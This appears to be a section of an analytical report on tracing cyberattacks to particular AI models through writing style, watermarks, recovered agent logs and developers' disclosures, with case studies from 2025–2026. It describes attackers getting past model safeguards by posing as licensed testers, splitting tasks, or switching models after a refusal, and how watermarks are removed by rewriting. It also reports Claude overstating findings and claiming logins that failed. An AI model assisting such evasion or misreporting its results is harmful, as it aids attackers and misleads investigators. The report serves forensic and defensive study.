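Only the first result looks strong enough for a criminal case, and it depends on unedited prose from a version of the model that the classifier was trained on. All six results also depend on the true model being among the candidates. If the attacker might have used GLM 5.2, a match with Claude is very weak evidence. ATLAS attributed 84.7% of GLM's texts to Claude, so even if it also attributed all of Claude's texts to Claude, the likelihood ratio between the two would be only 1.2.

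A larger sample does not necessarily solve this. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of JADEPUFFER's code, but they came from the same operation and are not independent. A classifier that mistook one piece for another model's work would probably make the same mistake with most of the rest, so multiplying the ratios for all of them would soon produce near-certainty that the evidence does not justify. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends presenting a style match as a probability, not as the kind of proof a cryptographic signature provides.

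### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's output easier to recognise by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and usually has several reasonable options. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to split the possible tokens into two halves before each choice, then slightly favours one half. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured tokens. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more, so a single marked paragraph could be much better evidence than a match of style.

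A watermark works only where the model has a real choice of what to write next. In code, the rules of the language and the names already in use often leave only one sensible next token, and a watermark can't favour another without breaking the program. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that a token in such *low-entropy* output can't reliably carry a mark if it would have been the same whatever the key. Comments leave more freedom, but Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *CODE ACROSTIC* that existing code watermarks became much less effective once somebody deleted the comments. The short commands that an intruder runs on a victim's computer leave even less choice.

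Rewriting code can also remove evidence of its origin. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a mark that software adds to finished code by adjusting details such as names and the form of expressions. When a strong model rewrote the code, it chose all of these details anew, which erased the mark. About a third of the marks survived rewriting by the much older GPT-3.5, but only because it left so much of the code unchanged.

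Some watermarks are more durable. *SWaRL* (2026) reports a watermark whose detectability fell by less than 10% on two sets of programming tasks after a language model rewrote the code. That model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen, was far weaker than those an attacker could use today. In *RoCoMark* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained their watermark over several rounds against a model that repeatedly rewrote the code, and report that it held up against rewriting by five models. Even a durable watermark is more useful for showing that a model was involved than for clearing it, because if the mark is missing, somebody may have removed it.

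The software that runs a model adds a watermark by favouring some tokens over others, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model themselves can skip that step and have no watermark to remove. A developer could instead try to train the model to produce the watermark, but users can train an open-weight model further, which may weaken it.

When people use a model through its developer's own service, the obstacle is partly the developer's incentives. Ko and colleagues point out that a watermark exists only if the developer chooses to add one. The developer would normally hold the key too, so a victim would need its cooperation to look for the mark. A developer worried about its reputation might prefer not to add a watermark, since a mark in an attacker's code could still prove that its model was involved long after it had deleted the logs.

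## Chat logs recovered from attackers

If investigators can read an attacker's conversations with a model, they don't have to guess which model it was from its style. During 2026, security companies described logs from roughly twenty attackers, and several contained the model's exact name. Hugging Face also recovered its intruder's logs, but they didn't include the model's name. The attackers described below mostly used popular coding tools, which keep much fuller records.

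### What a coding agent leaves on a computer

A coding agent such as Claude Code usually relies on a model running on the developer's servers, but the agent's software runs on the user's computer and saves a transcript there so that the user can resume the session later. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code keeps these transcripts for 30 days by default, as unencrypted text. They are separate from anything on Anthropic's servers, so an attacker who used an account with zero data retention could still have a full record on their own disk.

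Anthropic warns users that Claude Code's transcripts record whatever passes through the agent's tools, including the contents of documents, the output of commands and any passwords they contain. The transcripts also accumulate quickly, and Willison (2025) had 379 megabytes of them from ordinary programming. Users can shorten the 30-day retention period to one day, delete the transcripts, or stop Claude Code from writing them.

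Other coding tools leave similar files. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues what Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity store on a computer. The main items differ in how much they can prove.

| What remains | What an investigator can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | The user's requests, the agent's commands and the results | Whether events outside the computer happened as recorded |
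| Settings | Which models the user had set up, and what the agent could do without asking | Which model the user chose for a given task |
| Login files | The account, often with an email address | Whether the user had stolen the account |
| Lists of past sessions | When and how often somebody used the agent | Who was at the keyboard |

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, tested how much they could reconstruct from what OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with models from several developers, leaves on disk. They installed it on a virtual computer, copied the whole disk before and after each action, and compared the copies. The model's name and version appeared in the general settings and in the record of each session. If the user switched models partway through, the transcript recorded the switch. Every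 command had an identifier, which also appeared on a later entry with the result and the time. When a user deleted a session, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript and removed it from the list of sessions, so the text remained on the disk.

The recovered logs are incomplete because OpenClaw doesn't save the model's full input at each step, and several developers provide only a summary of the model's reasoning. Investigators can therefore often establish what the agent did but not why.

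### What a log proves about the model, the date and the action

The model name in a transcript can identify the exact version, and unlike a style classifier, this method doesn't need a list of candidate models. If the attacker's tool connected directly to the developer's service, there is usually little reason to doubt the name. But if the requests went through another company, that company could have substituted a different model, and the transcript might still show the one the attacker requested.

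An investigator also has to match each action with the model in use at the time. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined an attacker who built an agent on OpenClaw to find weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The attacker's first model refused the work, and the attacker then switched to a model without restrictions, which complied. Someone who read only the early sessions could have blamed the developer of the model that refused.

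Dates in a transcript normally come from the clock of the computer that wrote it, which its owner can set to any time. The dates are more convincing when they agree with a clock the attacker didn't control, such as the one on the victim's server. If the two differ by a whole number of hours, the machines may only have been using different time zones.

Proving that an action happened takes more care, because a transcript mixes records of commands with the model's account of its work. AgentDFIR, a small open-source tool for investigating AI agents, grades each action by the evidence for it. An action is "requested" if a person asked for it and "reported" if the model wrote that it had happened. It is "observed" if the transcript records the command, "corroborated" if evidence from outside the transcript, such as the computer's system logs, confirms it, and "contradicted" if there is evidence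 that it never happened. The comment in JADEPUFFER's code about a copy of the data on another server would count only as "reported", since Clark found no sign that anyone had made the copy.

Even a genuine log can leave an AI's role in an attack unproven, as two of Talos's cases show. One attacker had a model write a series of emails to promote a mobile game. The log confirmed that the model wrote them, but not that anybody sent them. Another attacker had taken over hundreds of computers to generate cryptocurrency and used AI throughout their own servers. Payments to the attacker's wallet confirmed that the scheme worked, but none of the recovered conversations connected the AI with the software that ran the scheme. The evidence supports only an attack by someone who also used AI, though an investigator who found a chatbot on the attacker's server could easily report an "AI-powered" attack.

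Talos also had difficulty deciding who was an attacker. Companies pay researchers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these researchers' logs look much like a criminal's. One set of files listed the systems the user had permission to test and the payment for each kind of flaw, which suggested honest work. In other cases, Talos could not tell whether the client existed. Confirming that would require a contract, which a longer transcript would not provide.

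### Logs from hacked and exposed servers

The best-known recovered logs concern a breach of nine Mexican government organisations, which lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. VentureBeat reported that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered the breach while testing new ways to hunt for intruders. Gambit published its technical report in April. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts, which Claude Code used to produce and run 5,317 commands in 34 sessions on the victims' systems. Gambit credited Claude Code with roughly three-quarters of the commands that the attacker ran remotely.

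Separately, the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn stolen data into 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. A 17,550-line program, rather than Claude Code, sent the data to OpenAI's API, so an investigator who recovered only the Claude Code conversations could have missed OpenAI's model.

Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic thus accepted that its model was involved, despite the risk to its reputation, but two of the supposed victims, Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute, dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Anthropic is better placed than the agencies to confirm that its model was used, since it could look for the accounts in its own records, but its response is weak evidence of how much data left the Mexican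 systems.

Dragos, an industrial security company, provided some further support. According to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, it separately investigated an attempt to reach a water utility's control systems during the same campaign and described Claude's part in it. VPNCentral found no statement about the case on Anthropic's or OpenAI's website, so most of the public learned of Anthropic's confirmation through the press.

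OALABS, a group of malware researchers, obtained its logs from the owner of a server that an attacker had taken over and was using to attack other organisations. The owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and gave the files to OALABS. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions, along with tools and files that documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a limited extent, GPT-5.2-Codex.

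The attacker had copied Claude Code, with all its history, from a web developer's server, so the earliest sessions in those files were the developer's own harmless projects. OALABS put the sessions in date order and worked out that the attacker had broken into the server on 2 February 2026 and made the copy on 16 February. An investigator who assumed that all the sessions came from one person could have accused the developer, whose name and projects appeared throughout the files.

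The logs also revealed the attacker's identity. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker had asked Claude for help with a CV that contained a full name, location and education, and later confirmed a home internet address while checking a machine for intruders. Identifying the model and identifying the attacker usually require different evidence, but these logs contained enough to do both. They did not show whether the attacker made money from the stolen data.

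Two companies read the conversations of Aur0ra, a ransomware group also known as Aurora. Gambit found an exposed server with 28 sessions between the hackers and Cursor's agent, starting on 8 April 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent was running Claude Sonnet and that the hackers used it against ten victims. The two articles give different end dates, 21 May and 26 May. Reuters reviewed the data and independently identified six of the victims, which helps confirm the attacks but not which model the hackers used.

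CloudSEK (2026) found an Aurora operator's home directory open to anyone on the internet. It held Cursor chat logs, a history of typed commands and the ransomware. The ransom note inside the ransomware matched Aurora's published note character for character, and four of the organisations in the operator's records later appeared on the website where Aurora names its victims. CloudSEK named Cursor but not the model, so its report would not have been enough to link Anthropic to the attacks.

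Gambit and CloudSEK may have studied the same operator. Gurucul's *Aurora ransomware targets ESXi, abuses Cursor Agent for exploitation* reproduces Gambit's indicators of compromise, and one file signature and two server addresses in it also appear on CloudSEK's list. However, Gambit's sessions ended in May, while CloudSEK's record ran to July and showed active use of Cursor in its final weeks. The two companies may have had different parts of the same operator's files, or files from two people who shared servers. The overlap makes both companies' reports more credible, but they shouldn't count as two independent examples of attackers leaving their logs behind.

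Talos worked from a larger collection, taken from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. More sessions did not always mean more evidence. One Portuguese speaker left 64 sessions, in which the model ran more than 500 commands. A Chinese speaker left only two, but the agent took more than 4,200 actions in them. Talos recovered no conversations from a French-speaking attacker who harvested passwords from 54 systems, but it did have the attacker's standing instructions for the AI, a list of 121 kinds of command the AI could run without asking, and the tools that resulted.

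Talos's report seldom names the model used in a particular case. It usually refers to "AI" or "the model", and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes the French speaker's software as "an undisclosed AI tool". Security researchers can have good reasons to leave out the name: they may want to emphasise that the problem affects every developer, or they may not be sure which model was used. Either way, readers learn that criminals use AI but not which developer to hold responsible.

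CrowdStrike, another security company, was more specific about four groups active between May and August 2026, all of which had left their AI systems openly accessible on web servers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, gives the model versions used by two of them. One group, which worked in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 organisations with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other, a Chinese-speaking group, relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 and also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat. Anthropic gave WIRED no comment before publication, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, so the identification of the models rested on CrowdStrike's analysis.

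The DeepSeek models are open-weight, so an attacker can run them on their own computers. The attacker's files may then be the only record of which model was used, which makes recovered logs one of the few ways an open-weight developer could face public blame for an attack. If the attacker uses DeepSeek's models through a hosted service instead, the company that runs the service may also have records.

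Researchers have made at least two more finds of this kind. In one case, which Bot Mutiny also summarised, someone who attacked South Korean banks had left Claude Code session histories in open directories. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another, an exposed server from an operation called Bissa scanner, which had used Claude Code and recorded more than 900 successful break-ins.

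### Phones and laptops after physical attacks

Police who have an attacker's phone or laptop can sometimes read the attacker's chat logs, even if the attacker never exposed a server. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas and died at the scene. Six days later the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, announced that the soldier had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. This response confirmed that ChatGPT had been involved, so the public did not have to rely on the police alone.

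In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Federal court papers against an alleged accomplice mentioned that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but did not name the program. The investigators very probably knew which one it was, but readers of the court papers could not have known which developer to blame.

ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models. Which model an attacker used hardly matters for OpenAI's reputation, but anyone testing whether a particular model's safeguards had failed would need to know the version. That information may be stored on a phone. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier study of ChatGPT's mobile app, in which researchers found the model version stored with each conversation.

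Police probably recover chat logs in a larger share of physical attacks than of cyberattacks. Physical attackers are often dead or under arrest within hours, and the police then have their devices, whereas hackers may be in another country and may never be caught. Recovery also depends on whether the police can unlock the device and whether the attacker has deleted the conversations. The police do not always publish what they find, as the Palm Springs case shows.

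### Forged and altered logs

A plain-text transcript is easy to edit, and an attacker might alter one to protect an accomplice, to seem more advanced, or to embarrass a developer. Someone could also invent entire conversations. Long logs used to be harder to fake because few people would bother to write 1,000 sessions, but a language model can now generate them with little effort.

A fake transcript of an attack is still hard to pass off as real, because it has to match other people's records. If it shows a command reaching a company's server at a certain minute, the server's logs may have an entry for that minute. Real transcripts also tend to contain details an outsider couldn't have made up, such as the names of internal machines or the text of stolen files, which the victim can check. Reuters did a test of this kind when it identified Aur0ra's victims.

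The model's name determines which developer is blamed, but it is the detail in a log that a victim is least able to check. A forger who changes only that name in a genuine log is therefore much harder to detect. Suppose the intruders at the freight company had used a rival's model and then replaced its name with Arden's throughout their saved sessions. Every command and date would still match the company's records, so the company could confirm the whole attack and have no way of knowing that the model was wrong.

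Four other kinds of evidence might expose the change:

- **The developer's records.** Arden could search for the account and the times in the log. If it had kept the data and found nothing, the log would be suspect. Once Arden had deleted the data, finding nothing would prove little.
- **Traces elsewhere on the computer.** The forger would also have to change the settings, the login files and any backups. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps a separate running log, and that a command which appears there but not in the transcript can be a sign of tampering. OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes those running logs once they are more than 24 hours old, so the investigator would have to be quick.
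- **Encrypted reasoning.** Some developers return the model's reasoning in an encrypted form, and the tool saves it in the transcript. A forger who changed the name would leave behind a block of data from the wrong developer. One who copied a block from a real session with Arden's model would risk having Arden decrypt it and find reasoning about something else. This could be the strongest test of all, but it depends on the developer's help.
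- **Style.** A recovered log can hold a great deal of unedited prose, and the investigator has a definite claim to test, namely that Arden's model wrote it. A clear mismatch would be a good reason to look further.

Investigators can make later changes to a log easy to detect. When AgentDFIR copies a file, it calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It also records who handled the evidence. A court could then be confident that nobody had edited the log after collection, but not that the log was genuine, because one the attacker had forged before collection would also have a valid hash.

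None of the cases above is known to involve a forged log. Most of the attackers apparently did not expect anyone else to read their files, which is a reason to trust the logs, because people seldom forge records they mean to keep private. This argument becomes weaker as these finds attract publicity, since an attacker who knows that researchers search for open directories could leave a forged log in one for them to find.

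### How often careful attackers leave logs

Researchers found nearly all of these logs because someone was careless. Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios that the attackers had exposed theirs by accident. The four groups CrowdStrike described, Aur0ra and the Bissa scanner operation left servers open, and the attacker in OALABS's case kept everything on a machine whose owner could access and copy it. Researchers have no comparable view of attackers who avoid such mistakes.

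The recovered logs show that tracing is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Twenty sets of logs could come from 40 attackers if half were careless, or from 20,000 if one in a thousand was. Guru and colleagues report 832 banned accounts, which gives a very rough sense of scale. Even if all twenty attackers were among them, they would make up only 2.4%. The true share of attackers whose logs are recovered could well be lower, because the 832 accounts include only misuse that one developer detected. It could also be higher, because Talos and others may hold many logs that they have not described publicly.

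People who are good at breaking into networks can still be bad at securing their own. The attacker who sent Claude a CV was plainly a beginner at hiding, but CrowdStrike judged two of its four groups to be relatively sophisticated, and CloudSEK described a methodical operator who had compromised more than twenty organisations. Intelligence agencies and the best criminal groups may be more disciplined, and they are also the attackers whose use of AI would worry people most.

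Recovered logs are also a poor basis for comparing developers. Claude appears in most of the cases where researchers named a model, but attackers may prefer it or it may be popular with programmers in general. Coding agents also save transcripts on the user's disk, while chatbot conversations in a web browser are stored mainly by the developer. If attackers used a developer's models mostly through a browser, those models would seldom appear in recovered logs, however often they were misused.

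Statisticians have a way of estimating how many cases nobody has seen, which biologists use to count fish. It compares two lists compiled independently:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

List A could be the accounts that a developer had banned, and list B the attackers whose logs researchers had recovered. If list A had 832 entries and list B had 20, with 5 on both, the estimate would be 832 × 20 ÷ 5, or about 3,300 attackers. The 5 is invented for this example. A real calculation would have to leave out accounts that the developer banned only because researchers had shown it the logs, as may have happened in the Mexican case. The estimate would probably still be too low, because careless attackers are more likely than careful ones to be on both lists. Only the developer can count the overlap, because only it knows which accounts it has banned.

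## What developers' own records show, and what they choose to publish

A developer's own records are the best evidence of which model an attacker used. Logs recovered from attackers' computers come mostly from careless people, while a developer's records also cover careful attackers, as long as they used its service and the developer noticed them before deleting the data. Outsiders see only what the developer publishes and can seldom check it.

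### From a flagged conversation to a victim

An investigation often starts with an automated warning, but a single request may look too innocent to set one off. The spies whose campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 divided their work into small technical tasks and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. They were eventually detected because the attack was sustained, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Other investigations start with a tip. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a scam network in Cambodia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Without those tips, the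 developers might have deleted the evidence without reading it.

Once investigators have one account, they look for others that the same people run. The accounts may share an email address, a payment card, an internet address or standing instructions for the model. Anthropic found propagandists who had reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A developer can also connect accounts on other companies' services by matching its model's output to posts there. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. Their users generated batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts with no visible tie to Rybar.

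The conversations may then show who the users are. In one case, users asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. From this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial governments. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was being interviewed for a job at a security company. It doesn't explain how it knew, but the student may have asked the chatbot for help with the application. If attackers keep personal details out of their prompts, the developer may learn only their language and likely country.

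A developer can usually identify the targets from the prompts, because an agent needs to know which organisation to attack, but it is harder to tell which attacks succeeded. In the November 2025 case, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. An investigator who believed every success in the log would have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic found about 30 targets and confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". To confirm a break-in, a developer generally needs evidence from the victim or from somebody else who can see the victim's systems.

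The developer can establish which model was used more reliably than anything else about an attack. Its servers record which version answered each request, and the attacker cannot edit that record, though they could edit a transcript on their own computer. If people can reach a model only through its developer, there may be no other reliable record of the version.

Even so, developers often publish less than they know. In its accounts of its best-known 2025 cases, Anthropic named Claude Code, which works with several Claude models, but not the model version used. In September 2026 it named only three model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, for all its cyber cases together. OALABS and CrowdStrike, working from recovered logs, had published exact versions such as Claude Opus 4.5. Without the version, readers can't tell whether the safeguards that failed are still in use. Anthropic did say it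 had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Customers will find that reassuring, but Anthropic is the only source for it.

### Three attacks that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it. Anthropic called the criminal GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for anyone it catches misusing AI. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code helped with the break-ins, analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000.

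In standing instructions to Claude Code, the criminal claimed to be testing networks under official contracts. Cisco Talos had trouble judging such claims, but the ransom notes showed this one was false, because an honest tester would not threaten to sell a client's data.

The victims must have known about the extortion, because the notes appeared on their screens when their computers started, but there is no sign that any of them knew about Claude's role. Anthropic mentions no outside tip in this case, and a patient human could easily have written a ransom note quoting a company's accounts. Even after the report came out, a victim would have struggled to recognise itself, because Anthropic named none of the organisations, printed "simulated" examples instead of the real prompts and notes, and shared its technical indicators only with selected partners. Nobody else could match the case with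 a known breach, so Anthropic's account was the only public evidence that Claude was involved.

The espionage campaign was more serious. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. On 13 November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

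Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese hackers, and its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. A victim can observe an intruder only while the intruder is in its network, whereas Anthropic could follow the group's whole working week. Office hours are still weak evidence, because many countries share a time zone and anyone can fake a schedule. The overlap with earlier hackers should be stronger evidence, but Anthropic published no details.

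Some outsiders learned about Claude's role before the announcement because Anthropic notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Nobody seems to have discovered it independently. CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown and quoted no victim or security company that had identified Claude on its own. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely used security tools, which investigators find in many ordinary break-ins. The speed of the attack might have led a victim to suspect an AI agent, but it would not have revealed which model it was.

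In September 2026, Anthropic described a spying operation that another company had already seen from the outside. The group behind it, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. The group used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. It had also broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, in order to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

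Microsoft had published a report on the hotel attacks in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that Microsoft had linked the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic judged its own evidence consistent with public reporting that made the same connection. Because Anthropic knew of that reporting, the two companies' agreement about Russia is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Their agreement about the attack itself is more persuasive, because Microsoft had described how the attackers stole data and delivered malware, and Anthropic had seen people using Claude to run the same scheme.

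Outsiders therefore knew about this attack, and had a good idea who was behind it, two months before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's report added Claude's role. Anthropic credits Microsoft with describing the method but not with identifying the model, and an investigator examining a hotel guest's infected phone would have had no obvious way to identify the model. The malware might have looked machine-written, but only the conversations with Claude showed that an agent was managing the whole cycle of detection and repair.

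Anthropic published indicators of compromise with this report so that security teams could search their own systems for signs of the group. If a company found one of the listed server addresses in its systems, and nobody had published that address before, it would have good reason to believe that Anthropic had seen the attackers at work. It would still have to trust Anthropic's claim that the attackers had used Claude. Some of the indicators will go out of date quickly, because a file's signature changes each time an agent rebuilds the file.

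### OpenAI's disclosures about ChatGPT

In at least one case, outsiders worked out that attackers were using AI, and a developer was then able to name a model. In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported, with high confidence, that a hacking group it called UTA0388 was using language models. Volexity acknowledged, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence of LLM usage". It based its conclusion on the combination of the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. This evidence could not have shown which company's model the group used.

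OpenAI could use its own account records to link UTA0388 to ChatGPT. In the same month, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the group's. One account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent the group's *phishing* messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. Some of the code that users worked on with ChatGPT also resembled malware that Volexity had described. The email address is much stronger evidence, because different programmers can write similar code, while an address normally belongs to one person or group. Volexity had evidence from the victims' side and OpenAI had the accounts, so each report made the other more believable. OpenAI also saw the group looking into DeepSeek's models, but could not tell whether the group later used them.

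OpenAI's newer reports are mostly about propaganda, where the model's output ends up in public. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The group with the work reports used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI printed screenshots of the resulting posts on X. Outsiders could confirm that such posts existed, but they had to rely on OpenAI for the claim that ChatGPT had produced them.

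OpenAI does not appear to have exaggerated the foreign campaign against it. It rated the campaign in the lowest category of a standard scale of influence, found almost no engagement from real people, and admitted that it could not establish which institution the second group's users belonged to. OpenAI might have been tempted to exaggerate because it depends on data centres and believed that a network connected with the second group had spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data.

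The two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 would have been even harder to connect with ChatGPT from outside. The first, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", was a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published was original work by local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. A style classifier would have correctly attributed that work to people. The operators used ChatGPT for other things, such as fake leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but officials could establish that a document was false without learning how it had been made.

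In the other operation, people posing as seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications, using ChatGPT to improve the articles and write to editors. The accounts seemed to come from Iran. OpenAI did not identify the people responsible or name the publications, so readers of those publications can't tell from its report which articles ChatGPT helped with, even though the articles are public.

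### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Security researchers immediately criticized Anthropic's announcement of the Chinese espionage campaign. Many had expected it to include the usual evidence. Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques it described were standard and detectable with existing products. A researcher known as djnn told The Stack that very little of the report was verifiable. It named none of the attackers' tools and gave companies no way to tell whether they were at risk. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Easterly argued that without them, nobody could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated.

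Others questioned Anthropic's motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun was not neutral, since Meta had released open-weight models of its own, but Anthropic did have something to gain. Reporting that Claude could do most of a spy agency's hacking made the model look powerful, and Anthropic also argued in the report that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

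Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. He said it also could not reveal all its evidence about China. There are ordinary reasons to withhold such information. Attackers can abandon a server once its address is published, and knowing how they were caught helps them avoid being caught again. The private recipients could have checked at least some of Anthropic's account, but CyberScoop quoted none of them as having done so, and the public had to take it on trust that anyone had checked.

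Anthropic's commercial interest affects some of its claims more than others. It had little reason to invent the claim that Chinese spies had used Claude. The admission was embarrassing, because the spies got past its safeguards by lying about who employed them. The authorities and organisations it had notified could also have contradicted a false story. Anthropic volunteered that Claude had made things up and that most of the attacks had failed. Its claim about how much Claude did by itself deserves more caution, because a higher figure makes the model look more capable.

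That figure, 80 to 90%, is also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace of the attack, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not say what it was a percentage of, whereas Gambit counted commands in the Mexican case. In one of two examples for which Anthropic gave times, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share of the work in these examples comes to between about 86% and 99%, which would make Anthropic's figure look cautious.

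But the times leave out the work people did beforehand to build the software that divided up the attack and sent Claude its tasks. Klein called building it the hardest part of the whole system. The human share would be larger if it included this work, and larger again if it reflected the importance of each decision. Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found much of the account plausible but doubted the claimed autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, thought existing scripts and frameworks could have achieved similar efficiency. Her objection concerns uplift, or how much Claude added to what the attackers could already do. Claude could have done 90% of the work and still have added little if ordinary software would have done it nearly as well. Klein's estimate that the campaign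 would otherwise have needed about ten people suggests a substantial saving in labour, but Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind it.

Anthropic also misstated the speed of the requests, which was part of its evidence that Claude acted autonomously. Its first summary gave the peak as "thousands of requests per second". A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person to type, but it doesn't show that Claude was making the decisions, since the attackers' software could have sent requests at that rate according to a fixed plan. Outsiders didn't have the logs, so they depended on Anthropic to notice the error.

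Another objection was that the story made little sense. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, pointed out that Chinese state hackers could have used private models, and that a large American developer was likely to notice them. She suspected that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. There are simpler explanations. Claude may have been better at the work, the group may have expected its false names and small tasks to protect it, or it may not have bothered to use a safer model. OpenAI was likewise unable to explain why Chinese propagandists had chosen ChatGPT over Chinese models.

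The indicators in the September 2026 report addressed much of Beaumont's complaint. Martin wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, and contrasted it with similar reports from OpenAI, which lacked indicators. Easterly's complaint is harder to address, because indicators don't show how much the model contributed. Somebody would have to read the conversations to establish that. Publishing them could expose the victims and teach other attackers, but a developer could show them to outside investigators in confidence, as OpenAI did when it gave METR and Redwood Research the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's November 2025 report mentions no such review.

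### What silence would look like

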